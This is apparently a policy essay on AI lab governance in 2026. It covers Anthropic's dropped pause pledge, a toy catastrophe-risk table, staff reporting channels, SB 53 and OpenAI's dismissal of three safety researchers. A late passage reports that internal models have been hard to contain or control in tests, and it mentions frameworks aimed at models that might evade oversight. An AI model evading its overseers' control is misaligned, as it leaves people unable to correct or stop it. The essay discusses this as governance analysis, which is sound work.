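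Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to thezvi, was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state law.

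These appeals would be more useful to a legislator if each included the cost of the safeguard and the risk it would reduce, as items on the Pentagon's unfunded priorities lists do. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations include neither the cost of a missing safeguard nor the amount of risk it would remove. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) makes safety "backstopped by law" one of five areas in which the company assesses its progress, so Anthropic could add those figures to that report.

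### Should one company promise to stop alone?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It said this was partly because a company pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether this is right depends on how much a pause would reduce a developer's chance of leading. Suppose two developers are competing, and whichever leads determines the risk for everyone. The careful one has a 70% chance of leading and would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe if it did, compared with 3% for the careless one. The overall chance is then 1.6% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3%). If the careful developer paused to improve its safeguards, it could cut its own figure to 0.2%, but it would be less likely to lead.

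| Careful developer's chance of leading | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 70%, no pause | 1.6% |
| 60% after a short pause | 1.3% |
| 50% after a longer pause | 1.6% |
| 30% after a very long pause | 2.2% |

Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause with a rival close behind than against a delay of a few weeks. Evidence from 2026 suggests a leading company can withstand some delay. In his reply to critics, Amodei said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, which probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. Karpf still described the company as winning in September. However, Anthropic could use the models itself during those months, so it gave up less than it would have by pausing development.

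OpenAI's two-week pause in August is a closer test of Anthropic's argument, but a short one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta speeding up, as the argument predicts. That doesn't show that Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

The main objection to dropping the promise is that executives have a strong reason to fund safeguards in advance if they know that work will stop when a model crosses a threshold. In the example, a careful developer that cut its figure to 0.2% in time would not have to pause and would keep its 70% chance of leading. The overall chance of catastrophe would be about 1%, lower than in any row of the table. Anthropic agrees that its earlier policy worked as a "forcing function" and hopes that the dated goals in its Roadmap will do the same. But missing a public goal would only embarrass the company, not stop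 its main work as missing the old commitment would have.

A promise has this effect only if people believe it. In the table's last row, a company that kept its promise would make a catastrophe more likely, so staff and rivals could reasonably expect the company to abandon it. Anthropic rewrote its promise before facing the situation it feared, which suggests the promise was never very strong. The rewrite also removed the pressure shortly before the company met its automated-research threshold, when the pressure would have mattered most.

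Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. It also promises to delay when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation Anthropic worries about most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

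A smaller promise might keep some of the pressure and be less of a burden. A developer could commit to a delay of up to four weeks, or to giving a fixed share of its chips to the missing safeguard until it is ready. The table suggests that a short delay can reduce the overall risk even when rivals carry on, so the developer would have less reason to break its promise.

thezvi makes a broader objection. Anthropic's strategy is to lead in both capability and safety, so that other companies copy its practices. If those practices are themselves inadequate, he argues, the strategy speeds up the race without making it safe.

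### What staff can do

Staff often know about a weak safeguard before the board does. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives a summary every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach involving a material safety risk. For complaints about the officer, staff must be able to report to a board member. Such a channel could have helped the fire brigade's concerns get past Grenfell Tower's managers.

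Anthropic's reporting channel is for breaches of the company's commitments. An employee who thinks Anthropic needs stronger security against foreign spies has no breach to report, because the company recommends that security without promising it. OpenAI's channel is somewhat wider because employees can also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework. They can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

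SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and to give their directors regular updates. It also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with it. The law's list of recipients does not include independent evaluators such as METR.

The omission may matter in light of OpenAI's announcement on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out.

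The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company needs rules about confidential information, especially if it invites evaluators inside, as OpenAI had recently promised to do. But other employees may now tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

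Some employees have taken their concerns outside their companies. After the summer's break-ins, more than 1,000 tech workers signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

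OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The report relies on unnamed employees, so it can't show how common these fears are, but neither company dismissed them in its reply.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but several of the checks described above apply mainly when a company releases a model. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use in some cases, to address models that might evade oversight. Anthropic's policy goes further and requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In California, developers must send the state summaries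 of the risks from internal use, but the public has no right to see them.
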